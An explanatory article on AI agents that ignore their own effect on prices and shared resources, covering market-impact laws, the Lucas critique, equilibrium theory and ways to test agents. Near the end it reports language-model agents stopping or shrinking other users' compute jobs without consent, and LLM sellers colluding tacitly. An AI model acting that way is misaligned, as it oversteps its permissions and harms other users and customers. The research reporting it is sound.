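# Agents that ignore how their own actions change the environment they model

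## What it means for an agent to ignore its own effect

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its environment and acts on it in pursuit of a measurable goal. The environment might be a stock market for a trading program or a road network for a navigation assistant. The agent chooses each action using a policy, a rule based on what it has observed and done so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between learning a policy by acting in the real environment and observing the results, and learning it from records produced by another policy. In a language-model agent, software describes the situation to a language model in text, the model writes back a choice, and the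 software carries it out. Many such agents may run on one base model, meaning the same trained model serves different users.

An agent's actions often affect what it observes. The agent's own effect is the change its actions cause in the prices, agents or resources it is modelling. An agent that ignores this effect makes the exogeneity assumption, which is that the process producing its observations does not depend on what it does. Sometimes this is exactly right. A program that bets on rainfall does not change the rain, and a household buying a litre of milk can safely treat the shelf price as fixed. The assumption gradually becomes less accurate as the agent grows or as copies of it multiply.

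Prices are the clearest example of something an agent can wrongly treat as fixed. Economists call an agent a price-taker if it treats the current price as fixed however much it trades, and they call the price change that an order causes the order's market impact. Other agents also adapt to what an agent does. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined Friday evening on which competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Shared resources, such as roads or computing capacity, fill up as agents use them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who are all recommended the same small road as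 the fastest route. So many take it that it is no longer the fastest. This is a case of performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data it is meant to predict.

### A buyer that moves the price

Suppose a buyer values each unit of a good at 110, and all units trade at the same final price of 100 + 0.1Q, where Q is the total quantity bought. The buyer therefore earns (110 − price) × Q, or 10Q − 0.1Q².

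A price-taker sees a price of 100 and a margin of 10 on every unit, so it orders more. The price rises, but the next unit still looks profitable as long as the price is below 110. The buyer stops only at Q = 100, where it has paid exactly what each unit is worth to it and so earns nothing.

A buyer that accounts for its own effect recognizes that buying one more unit raises the price of all the others. At 50 units the price is 105. The fifty-first unit would bring in 4.9 but add 0.1 to the cost of each of the other 50, or 5 in all, so the buyer stops at 50 and earns 250. Fifty units is its best response, the action that is best for an agent given what all the others do. The price-taker's best-response gap is the 250 it forgoes.

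The same market could have nine identical buyers, each counting its own effect and taking the other eight buyers' purchases as given. If those eight buy 80 units between them, the ninth faces a price that starts at 108. It earns (2 − 0.1q)q from q units, so its best response is to buy 10. The same holds for every buyer, so ten units each is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The nine buy 90 units at a price of 109 and earn 90 together. If they had bought 50 units in total, they would have earned 250 together. With N buyers, joint earnings are 1000N/(N + 1)², which falls as N grows. For ninety-nine buyers it is about 10, close to the result for a single buyer that ignores its own effect.

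Firms in a buyers' cartel practice the same joint restraint. They agree to buy less, which lowers the price they pay at the sellers' expense. If the price line reflects the cost of supplying each additional unit, cutting total purchases from 90 units to 50 raises the buyers' earnings by 160 and reduces the sellers' by 280. Higher earnings for the agents therefore don't prove that the outcome is better. The restraint also doesn't hold by itself, because each buyer can gain by breaking it. If eight buyers keep to their share of the 50 units, the ninth can raise its earnings from about 28 to about 77 by buying 28 units instead of 5.6.

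### Three failures that look alike

Agents can overbuy in this market for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The effect may have been absent from the training environment. If designers train the buyer on a replay of past prices, those prices stay the same however much the buyer orders. At a recorded price of 100, the reward is 10Q, so the best policy in the replay is to order without limit. More training on the replay cannot correct this, because its prices never respond to the buyer's orders.

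An agent may also be able to state its effect and still not act on it. A language model can explain correctly that large orders raise prices and then place an order sized as if they did not. Clean evidence of this is scarce, and the nearest comes from *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). In that study, 50 GPT agents chose each day between two identical roads, each of which became slower as more agents used it. Every prompt contained the rules of the game. When the researchers broadcast a tip naming the emptier road, plus a warning that other drivers might follow it, about 96% of the agents took the other road. When the researchers added the previous day's travel times, which showed that the recommended road had been faster, only 13% took it on average. The agents had enough information to see that switching would have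 saved time the day before. But in one run without the added times, most of the reasons that the researchers coded concerned what other drivers would do, so the agents may have just predicted the others badly.

Finally, an agent may account for its own action but not for similar agents doing the same. Ezaki and colleagues also ran their game without a broadcast. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other, and an agent on the busier road could have cut its time from 66 minutes to 55 if it alone had switched. All 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road, and each took 97 minutes. A single agent adds only 1.6 minutes to a road, so ignoring its own effect would have made little difference. Most of the added delay came from the other agents switching too.

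Researchers disagree about whether this omission is an error of reasoning. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, discuss the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of one agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, the agent takes its copy's choice as given and so defects. Meulemans and colleagues hold that the agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and so cooperate. The orthodox reply is that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and its choice does not cause its copy's.

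If all nine buyers run on one base model and are sure to pick the same quantity q, each earns (10 − 0.9q)q. Evidential reasoning then leads each buyer to choose the q that maximizes this, about 5.6 units, or 50 in total. The buyers therefore reach the cartel's quantity without communicating. How similarly agents on one model choose needs to be measured rather than assumed.

### From self-defeating forecasts to the Lucas critique

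Economists described this problem before anyone trained such an agent. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because publishing a forecast changes what people do. For example, a forecast of high wheat prices leads farmers to plant more, which lowers the price. The forecaster can correct for that reaction, but farmers then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

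Two 1954 papers, *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon on election polls, argued that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome after people have reacted, a correct forecast is a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both papers rely on R being continuous and the variables being bounded. Under those conditions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a value exists.

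To illustrate the theorem, suppose a forecast of P leads to a price of 300 − 2P, or to zero where that is negative. A forecast of 110 leads to a price of 80, a forecast of 80 leads to 140, and a forecast of 140 leads to 20, so each corrected forecast misses by more than the last. But a forecast of 100 leads to a price of 100. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on a series of failed forecasts converging on the right value, which Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called a tempting mistake in *Reflexive Prediction*.

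Even when a correct public forecast exists, Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R to find it, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), extended the argument from forecasts to policies. Economists at the time fitted statistical models to past data and used them to simulate the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the equations in such models summarise decisions people made under the old policy. A new policy changes which decisions are best, so it changes the equations.

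Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of high inflation to accompany low unemployment. In his model, sellers see the price of their own good but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, they mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own product and produce more. Output therefore responds only to the gap between actual and expected prices. While average inflation stays roughly constant, a stable trade-off between inflation and output appears in the data. If a government raises inflation permanently to exploit it, sellers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears.

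Lucas granted that the models forecast well over the short term, but denied that this was evidence of how well they could compare policies. An agent's score on recorded data is likewise evidence of how well it forecasts, while a decision to deploy it requires evidence of how well it compares policies. It is less clear how often Lucas's critique matters in practice, and some econometricians writing in the 1990s found little empirical evidence that it did.

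### The "solipsistic" argument

Trivedi and colleagues make a similar criticism of machine learning as a whole. They call its dominant approach solipsistic, after the philosophical position that only one's own mind exists, and identify three unstated assumptions in it. The first is exogeneity. The second is stationarity, which means that the data a system meets in deployment follow the same distribution as the data in training and testing. The third is that there is a single agent, so other parties appear, if at all, as patterns to predict rather than as actors who respond. As evidence, they point to how developers pretrain a model on fixed text, train it further against a frozen reward model (a learned scorer of answers) and measure it on fixed benchmarks, none of which changes when the model improves. Meulemans and colleagues make much the same criticism of standard reinforcement learning,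 which improves a policy on past data while the other learners in the environment keep changing.

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities do not depend on the agent's policy π. Once other actors adapt to the deployed policy, the probabilities depend on π and become P<sub>π</sub>(s′|s,a). The right description is then a Markov game, in which each agent's best response depends on the other agents' policies.

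A Markov decision process lets actions change the state, so a simulator in which orders move the price could teach the buyer to stop at 50 units. But it leaves out the possibility that sellers may change how they respond after watching the buyer for a month. A replay of past prices leaves out both the effect of the buyer's orders on the price and any change in how sellers respond.

Trivedi and colleagues go further and argue that optimisation of this kind can make an agent perform worse. They call a policy self-undermining if the adjustment that most improves its training score lowers its deployed performance. They show that this happens when other actors respond smoothly and their responses hurt the agent enough to outweigh the direct gain. The buyer is a simple example. Its score on recorded prices, 10Q, rises with every unit it buys, but its earnings in the live market, 10Q − 0.1Q², fall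 with every unit after the fiftieth. Since more capable systems exploit past regularities more heavily, they expect the problem to grow with capability. They therefore argue that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative, where cooperation means the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones.

Trivedi and colleagues name one test of the thesis. A critic may say that a capable enough model will predict how others respond, but if scale were enough, failures among interacting agents should shrink as models improve. Trivedi and colleagues deny that this is happening. Part of their evidence is a study in which language models defected unforgivingly in repeated games, but those models are now several generations old. Ezaki and colleagues found that their main model, with reasoning switched on, no longer met their full criterion for a population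 frozen on one road, though this single experiment does not show that the problem disappeared. A steady decline in failures across generations of models, with training still static, would be hard to reconcile with the thesis.

A model trained on fixed data may still learn that the world reacts to actions. The text of a textbook chapter on monopoly is fixed, but it describes markets that react, and a language model may learn from it how to work out the answer of 50 units. If models trained only on static material reliably acted on such knowledge in markets new to them, the assumption that the environment does not react would describe how developers train models, not how the models behave.

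Feedback does not always prevent accurate prediction. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a learner can efficiently find forecasts that remain accurate even though they influence the outcome. The learner does not need to know R in advance, and R need not be continuous. The proof assumes that the rule linking forecasts to outcomes stays the same, which adaptive opponents would violate. Such accuracy may also be of little use. Perdomo constructs a case in which the forecasts pass every calibration test but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

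The size and direction of the response matter as well. If others barely react to the agent, or react in ways that help it, the agent doesn't undermine itself, and Trivedi and colleagues expect standard methods to keep working in narrow domains. One of their examples, pricing algorithms that learn to charge more than the competitive price, fits the self-undermining pattern badly. These algorithms harm customers but benefit their owners, unlike a buyer that keeps ordering until it earns nothing.

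## Estimating whether the effect is large enough to matter

An agent's own effect is worth correcting only if it is large enough to change what the agent should do. The buyer in the earlier example faced a known price line, but in a real market someone has to estimate how far an order will move the price. Traders and researchers usually start from the square-root law:

I = Y σ √(Q/V)

I is the market impact, the average change in price between the start and end of the order, as a fraction of the price. Traders usually split a large order into many small trades, and Q is the total quantity across all of them. V is the quantity the whole market trades in a day, and σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. Y is a constant. Abbade and Costa (2026) put it at 0.5 to 1.0, depending on the market, in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading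 Environments*.

The time the trader takes to complete an order does not appear in the formula. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it runs and the other 1%. Both have essentially the same impact, so an agent cannot avoid moving the price by trading more slowly.

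With Y = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 0.01% of daily volume moves the price by 2% × √0.0001 = 0.02%, or 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A thousand such orders on the same side add up to 10% of daily volume and together move the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 63 basis points.

While an order is being filled, its impact also grows with the square root of the amount traded so far, so the trader pays, on average, two-thirds of the final impact. Whether that cost matters depends on how much the agent expects to earn. Suppose an agent forecasts that a share will rise by 20 basis points whatever it does, and that its own impact will fade before it sells. If it trades alone, its 0.01% order costs it about 1.3 basis points and it keeps most of the gain. If a thousand agents place the same order on the same forecast, they pay 42 basis points on average, for a net loss of 22.

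By the same arithmetic, an agent trading alone makes the most profit when its order is 1% of daily volume, where its impact equals the 20 basis points it forecast. Its profit falls to zero at 2.25%. Impact also falls more slowly than order size, so an order a hundred times smaller still has a tenth of the impact. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, warn that neglecting the cost of impact can turn a strategy that is profitable on paper into one that loses money.

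### Lasting and passing costs

Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss split the cost of trading into a part that comes from a lasting change in the price and a part that disappears when the order is complete. Abbade and Costa, who use the split to charge trading agents in a simulator, add the cost of crossing the gap between buying and selling prices. For a purchase of x shares at price P, their formulas are:

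- permanent cost = ½ α σ (x/V) x P
- spread cost = ε x P
- temporary cost = β σ (x/V) x P

Here ε is half the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and α and β are constants that must be fitted to the market. The lasting price change is α σ (x/V) P. The permanent cost includes a factor of ½ because the price rises gradually during the purchase, and the buyer pays on average only half the change per share.

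With α = β = 1, a volatility of 2% and a half-spread of 5 basis points, an order for 0.01% of daily volume costs 5.03 basis points, nearly all of it spread. An order for 10% costs 35 basis points, of which the spread is 5. A designer who charges every trade a flat fee that suits the small order will therefore underestimate the cost of the large one by about 30 basis points. These formulas make impact proportional to order size, so they give small orders much less impact than the square-root law does.

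Only an effect that outlasts the order can mislead an agent that later learns from the recorded prices. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect lasts. Some have argued that the impact settles at about two-thirds of its peak. Maitrier and colleagues point to a later study that followed prices for several days and found that the impact kept decaying, so two-thirds may just be the level at the end of the first day. They could not rule out a small permanent impact.

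### How widely the square-root law holds

The most complete test is by Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* They had nearly eight years of orders from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. For each liquid stock, they fitted impact to Q raised to a power δ rather than assuming a square root. Across 2,299 samples, δ averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they simulated prices with δ set to 0.5, they got the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so limited data explains nearly all of the variation. The average for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493, with a much wider spread. The results also contradicted two theories in which δ differs between stocks according to how their order sizes are distributed.

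Later work has mostly agreed. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reconstructed 1,012 orders in Apple shares from anonymous trading records and estimated δ at 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.66. That interval excludes a linear law but allows exponents well above or below 0.5, and the data cover only one stock. In October 2026, Bouchaud and colleagues still ranked the square-root law among the most robust regularities in the field, typically for orders of up to about 10% of daily volume.

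The impact of small orders is less certain. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018) studied about 8 million orders by US institutions. Impact grew with the square root of order size between roughly 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, but was closer to linear below that. If so, the order for 0.01% moves the price by about 0.6 basis points instead of 2. Maitrier and colleagues, however, found that the square root held in European index futures down to about 0.0005% of daily volume, using synthetic orders built from public trades. An older study of US orders, *Beyond the square root* (2014), favoured a logarithmic curve, which is also nearly linear for small orders. Above 10%, the records are hard to interpret, partly because traders may buy more when the price happens to be falling.

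Nobody has settled why the law holds. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives it from the near-unpredictability of price changes. Bouchaud and colleagues reply that this would require traders in an anonymous market to work out which trades come from the same trader, which they find implausible. The cause matters when applying the law to a market full of AI agents, because the evidence comes from markets with a different mix of traders. In the experiments of *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), the law broke down either without order splitting or when new offers did not replace those that an order had used up. If many similar agents withdrew their offers at once, the law could be inaccurate just when the effect was largest.

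### Measuring a particular agent's effect

An operator could measure the agent's effect on the price by withholding a random half of the orders it proposes and comparing how the price moves after placed and withheld orders. The agent's trading records alone are not enough, because a competent agent buys when the price is about to rise anyway, so price rises after its purchases reflect both its forecasts and its effect.

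Small effects are very hard to detect this way. If each order takes a day, the price typically moves by 200 basis points in that time for other reasons. Comparing 20,000 orders sent with 20,000 withheld would leave a standard error of 2 basis points, as large as the effect. The joint effect of a thousand agents is much easier to detect. If the operator switched them all on or off together, 80 days on and 80 days off would bring the standard error down to about 32 basis points, half the joint effect.

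A model fitted to public market data can give a wrong estimate of how a large order moves the price. Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues (2025), in *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?*, fitted a linear model and a neural network to trades in Microsoft and Amazon shares, then added a large order to each fitted model. The simulated price rose almost in a straight line and barely fell back afterwards, whereas with real large orders the rise slows and the price then clearly falls back.

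They explain that buy orders tend to follow buy orders because traders split large purchases into pieces. A statistical model treats the first piece as the cause of the next, so when the researchers insert a new order, the model generates spurious follow-up orders that push the price further. This is a small-scale example of the Lucas critique. Naviglio and colleagues got more realistic prices by letting only a fraction of the inserted order trigger further trading.

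### Adding up many agents' orders

The figure of 63 basis points assumes that a law about one trader's order also applies to the sum of a thousand traders' orders. If each order instead had a separate impact of 2 basis points and these impacts added up, the price would move by 2,000 basis points, or 20%.

In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) tested the two possibilities on 7.7 million orders by US institutional investors. They fitted a formula with a parameter that determines how the market responds to orders. At one setting it responds to each order separately and the impacts add up, and at another it responds only to the net quantity, purchases minus sales. In the best fit, the price impact was close to proportional to the square root of the net quantity, which supports the figure of 63. But this fit explained only 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes, and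 the data averaged about five orders per stock per day. A thousand orders on the same side is well outside what they observed.

Over short periods, price changes are roughly proportional to the net quantity traded. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, show that this can coexist with a square-root law for individual orders if different traders' orders are correlated over long periods. An operator who fits a straight line to price changes against net flow is therefore not measuring the impact of a single order.

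Correlation also changes the price impact a single trader experiences. If the other traders' orders are unrelated to its own, their effects cancel out on average, and the impact it observes follows the square-root law. If they tend to trade in the same direction as it does, the price moves against it even when its own order is tiny. Each of the thousand agents faces a move of 63 basis points, and removing its own order would reduce that by only about 0.03 basis points.

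### The case for ignoring one's own effect

Economists have long had a good argument for treating prices as fixed. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Roberts and Postlewaite, 1976) showed that the most a trader can gain by not treating prices as fixed shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. The result requires that a small change in the population changes the equilibrium price only slightly.

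In the earlier buyer example, suppose the number of sellers grows with the number of buyers N, so that the price is 100 + 0.1Q/N. If every buyer is a price-taker, each buys 100 units, the price is 110 and no buyer earns anything. If one buyer accounted for its own effect on the price, it would cut its purchase to 50 units and earn 250/N. This best-response gap is 250 with one buyer and 2.5 with a hundred. At that size, building an agent that models its own effect may cost more than it brings in.

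*Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) proves that in an auction with m buyers and m sellers, traders misstate what the good is worth to them by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. The share of possible gains that the market fails to realise shrinks as 1/m². The proof assumes that traders' valuations are independent.

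Mean-field approximations extend the argument to agents that act repeatedly. *Large population stochastic dynamic games* (Huang, Malhamé and Caines, 2006) and *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) replace the many other agents with a forecast of their average behaviour. Each agent chooses its best policy against that forecast, and the forecast has to match the average behaviour those policies produce. With N independent agents, the actual average typically differs from the forecast by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so a population a hundred times larger makes the error about ten times smaller. Under standard smoothness conditions, the most an agent could gain by abandoning the mean-field policy shrinks at least that fast as N grows.

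### Learning with a model that leaves out one's influence

These results describe agents that have already found their policies. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (Hamed, Marden and Shamma, 2026) studies whether agents with incomplete models settle down while they are still learning. Each agent sees only a signal, such as a price, and models how often each signal occurs given its memory and its own state, but not how everyone's actions produce the signals. In an empirical evidence equilibrium, every agent's policy is the best one according to its model, and every model matches the signal frequencies its agent observes in the long run. An agent can therefore be wrong about why prices move and never see data that contradicts its model.

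In the learning process, each agent first picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is its estimate of total future reward. All the agents' policies together then determine how often each signal occurs, and each agent adopts those frequencies as its new model. It then updates its Q-values, and the cycle repeats. This is a simplified form of Q-learning because the agents receive the exact long-run frequencies instead of estimating them from samples.

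Hamed and colleagues proved that the process converges if the agents' influence on the environment is weak enough. They assume that an equilibrium exists in which each agent's best action beats the alternatives by a clear margin. When influence is weak, a change of policy barely alters the signals, so the Q-values move by less than the margin and the best action stays the same. They also proved, without assuming a margin, that the process converges to an approximate equilibrium when agents choose better actions more often but not always.

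A two-agent example mixed an environment that ignores the agents' actions with one that responds to them. The policies converged when the responsive part had a weight of 0.9, but one agent's policy cycled without settling when the weight was 1. Policies can therefore converge even when the agents' influence is much stronger than the proof covers. It is still an open question what happens in general as agents come to dominate their environment.

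An agent can settle down without doing well. The lone price-taker that buys 100 units sees a price of 110 every day and predicts 110 for the next day. No other quantity looks better at that price, so the agent meets both conditions for an equilibrium while forgoing 250. The theorem's condition also limits the combined influence of all the agents' actions, so a thousand agents with negligible individual influence may still fail it if they can jointly move the environment a long way.

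### Why the argument needs independence

Large populations are predictable because individual differences cancel out. Suppose N agents trade equal amounts that add up to 10% of daily volume, and each is equally likely to buy or sell. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the typical (root-mean-square) imbalance between purchases and sales, as a share of daily volume, is

10% × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N)

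With ρ = 0 this shrinks as 1/√N, as in the mean-field results. With any positive ρ it never falls below 10% × √ρ, however many agents there are. Putting the imbalance into the square-root law, with the same Y and volatility as before, gives these price moves in basis points:

| Correlation between agents' choices | 1,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.025 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 53 |
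| 1 | 63 | 63 |

The second row uses the correlation that Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues thought reasonable for different US asset managers. Even this weak tendency to trade in the same direction stops the effect from shrinking as the population grows. Agents that share a base model could act far more alike.

Even when their orders are correlated, each of the thousand agents is right that changing its own order alone would barely move the price, so the price-taking argument holds for that choice. But a developer who updates the base model may change all thousand orders at once. For that decision, Q in the square-root law should be the combined net order of every agent whose behaviour would change.

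## Testing whether an agent takes its own effect into account

Knowing the size of an agent's effect does not show whether the agent allows for it. To find out, an evaluator compares what the agent chose with the best it could have chosen, given what everyone else did. If agent i chooses q<sub>i</sub>, the others choose q<sub>−i</sub>, and π<sub>i</sub> is agent i's payoff, its best-response gap is

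gap<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>q</sub> π<sub>i</sub>(q, q<sub>−i</sub>) − π<sub>i</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>, q<sub>−i</sub>)

Most steps in this test procedure come from the studies below, but no single study includes all of them.

### Reading a choice of 50 or 100

In the earlier example, a lone buyer values each unit at 110 and faces a price of 100 + 0.1Q. It should buy 50 units, while a price-taker buys 100. Whenever price rises linearly with the order, the best order is half the one that would push the price up to the good's value. The same rule holds in the Kyle model in finance, as *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) sets it out. A trader who knows that an asset is worth v buys (v − p<sub>0</sub>)/(2λ), where p<sub>0</sub> is the starting price and λ is the price rise per unit ordered. With v = 110, p<sub>0</sub> = 100 and λ = 0.1, the trader buys 50 units.

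An evaluator can therefore divide the agent's order by the break-even order. A ratio near 0.5 suggests that the agent counts its own effect, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it doesn't. The gap in this market is 0.1(q − q*)², where q* is the best response, so small errors cost little. Buying 60 units and buying 40 units both give a gap of 10, but only buying 60 suggests price-taking, so the evaluator should report the direction of the error along with the gap.

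Once there are several buyers, they can also hold back together. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses price-taking, the Nash equilibrium and joint profit maximisation as separate benchmarks for firms that choose quantities. For identical buyers they give these purchases and gaps per buyer:

| Number of buyers | Price-taking | Nash equilibrium | Joint restraint | Gap if all are price-takers | Gap if all show restraint |
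|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 49.4 |

The lone buyer gives the cleanest test because the two answers are far apart and there are no other buyers, so selfishness towards them can't explain an order of 100. With nine buyers, a price-taker buys only 1.1 units more than a buyer that responds correctly, and random variation between runs could easily hide that difference. The gap is also sixteen times larger for buyers that hold back together than for buyers that ignore their effect, so a large gap among many buyers can be a sign of cooperation.

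An evaluator can easily compute the wrong benchmark. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) corrects a derivation that set all traders' orders equal before calculating what one trader gains by changing its own. For nine buyers, the equilibrium is 10 units, but the faulty derivation gives 5.6, the amount a cartel would choose. An evaluator who used that figure would think a buyer that responds correctly is buying too much.

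### Running the test

The task, the wording and the agent's goal stay the same throughout, apart from the change that each step makes.

1. Test the agent alone, with the price rule stated, and repeat the run enough times to see how much its order varies.
2. Change how far the agent moves the price. If the slope falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the best order rises from 50 to 100. If the slope is zero, the agent should buy as much as the rules allow. An agent that orders 50 every time is not responding to its effect at all.
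3. Add other buyers whose purchases follow a script. If they buy 80 units between them, the best response is 10 and the break-even order is 20. Then replace the scripts with copies of the agent.
4. Remove the price rule and give the agent only a record of its past orders and the prices that followed.
5. Ask the agent what the price would be if it bought 60 units (106). Separately, give it a table of the profit at each quantity and ask it to choose.

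Each pattern of results suggests a different fault. An agent that picks 50 from the table but otherwise orders 100 can find a maximum but has not connected its order to the price. If it also answers 106, it knows its effect but does not act on it. An agent that succeeds only when the prompt states the rule has trouble learning its effect from data. An agent that succeeds against scripted buyers but fails among copies of itself has more likely mispredicted the other buyers.

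The evaluator should report the choice as well as the gap. The same mistake costs far less in a large market, as the earlier example with growing numbers of buyers and sellers showed, so it may not be worth fixing there.

The gap can be misleading when the other agents adapt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) computes how much more a firm would have earned by charging the best single price against its rivals' recorded prices. It also uses NashConv, the sum of all the firms' best-response gaps. The paper notes that the first measure does not account for rivals that would have responded to the different price. The measure therefore treats rivals' prices as exogenous, which is the same assumption the test is meant to detect in the agent. That assumption is correct for scripted rivals that never react. With adaptive rivals, the evaluator has to change the agent's policy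 and rerun the whole market.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) used the scripted design with sellers. Language models chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs, against a rival that played either the Nash equilibrium every round or the best response to the previous round. The models had access to past output, prices and profits but not the rule linking them. A seller that ignores its own effect on the price produces too much. The models, GPT-4 in particular, chose close to the optimum against both rivals. This is good evidence that even an older language model can learn its effect from feedback.

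When the models faced each other, they produced less than in the equilibrium, whereas price-takers would have produced more, and prices rose above the competitive level. The models' investment, which changes only a firm's own costs, stayed closer to the optimum than their output did. Deshpande and Jacobson take this as a sign of tacit collusion rather than an inability to optimise.

### Separate agents against one coordinator

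Most tests of language-model agents use richer tasks in which nobody has calculated each agent's best response. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max) on 77 scenarios in four environments, though not every model in every environment. In each scenario, several people wanted something from one limited resource. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served all of them, or each person had their own agent. The separate agents ran both with and without a way to message each other.

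In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a model produces. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens but the budget was only 100 million. The jobs started automatically, so unless an agent paused or cancelled some, the budget was spent on jobs that would never finish. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable. Teams that could exchange messages reached 30% with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5, compared with 64% and 32% for their coordinators. Without messages, the teams reached 7% and 2%.

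An agent that leaves forty jobs running uses up a budget that its own user also needs, so some of this shortfall could come from agents ignoring their own effect. But many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In a regression, the larger teams' lower scores were associated with fewer agents acting, later starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished. An agent that never acted may have overlooked its own use of the budget, or it may have expected another agent to fix the shortage.

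Other agents reacted to the shortage by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group score doesn't show that each agent limited its own use.

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not in teams of sixteen. The comparison somewhat favors the lead, because it was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

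The other three environments point to different causes:

- **Merge queue.** Four users wanted software fixes merged before a release deadline, with too little testing time for all of them. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 81% and 78% of the best possible value, against 92% and 93% for their coordinators. With a lead, a stated priority order and an early decision to drop the last fix, both reached 97%.
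- **Clinic.** Agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the routine patients they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70.5% of patients and their coordinator for 84.3%. Where a patient's details were spread over several calls, some agent held all the facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. Firmer booking instructions raised the teams' success to 95.3%.
- **Group orders and bookings.** One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent had not received it in time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, 73% succeeded if the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, against 46% with no change.

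A priority order, a booking rule and a block on unread messages all helped, though none of them gives an agent information about its own effect. The gap between teams and coordinators therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore their own effect. The design doesn't isolate selfishness either, because each team agent works for one user, the coordinator works for all of them, and the score measures the group's result. An evaluator could get closer to testing whether an agent accounts for its own effect by replaying each run of the token task with that agent's jobs cut back and everyone else's actions unchanged. Any extra work finished for the agent's own user would count towards its best-response gap.

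### Resources that grow back

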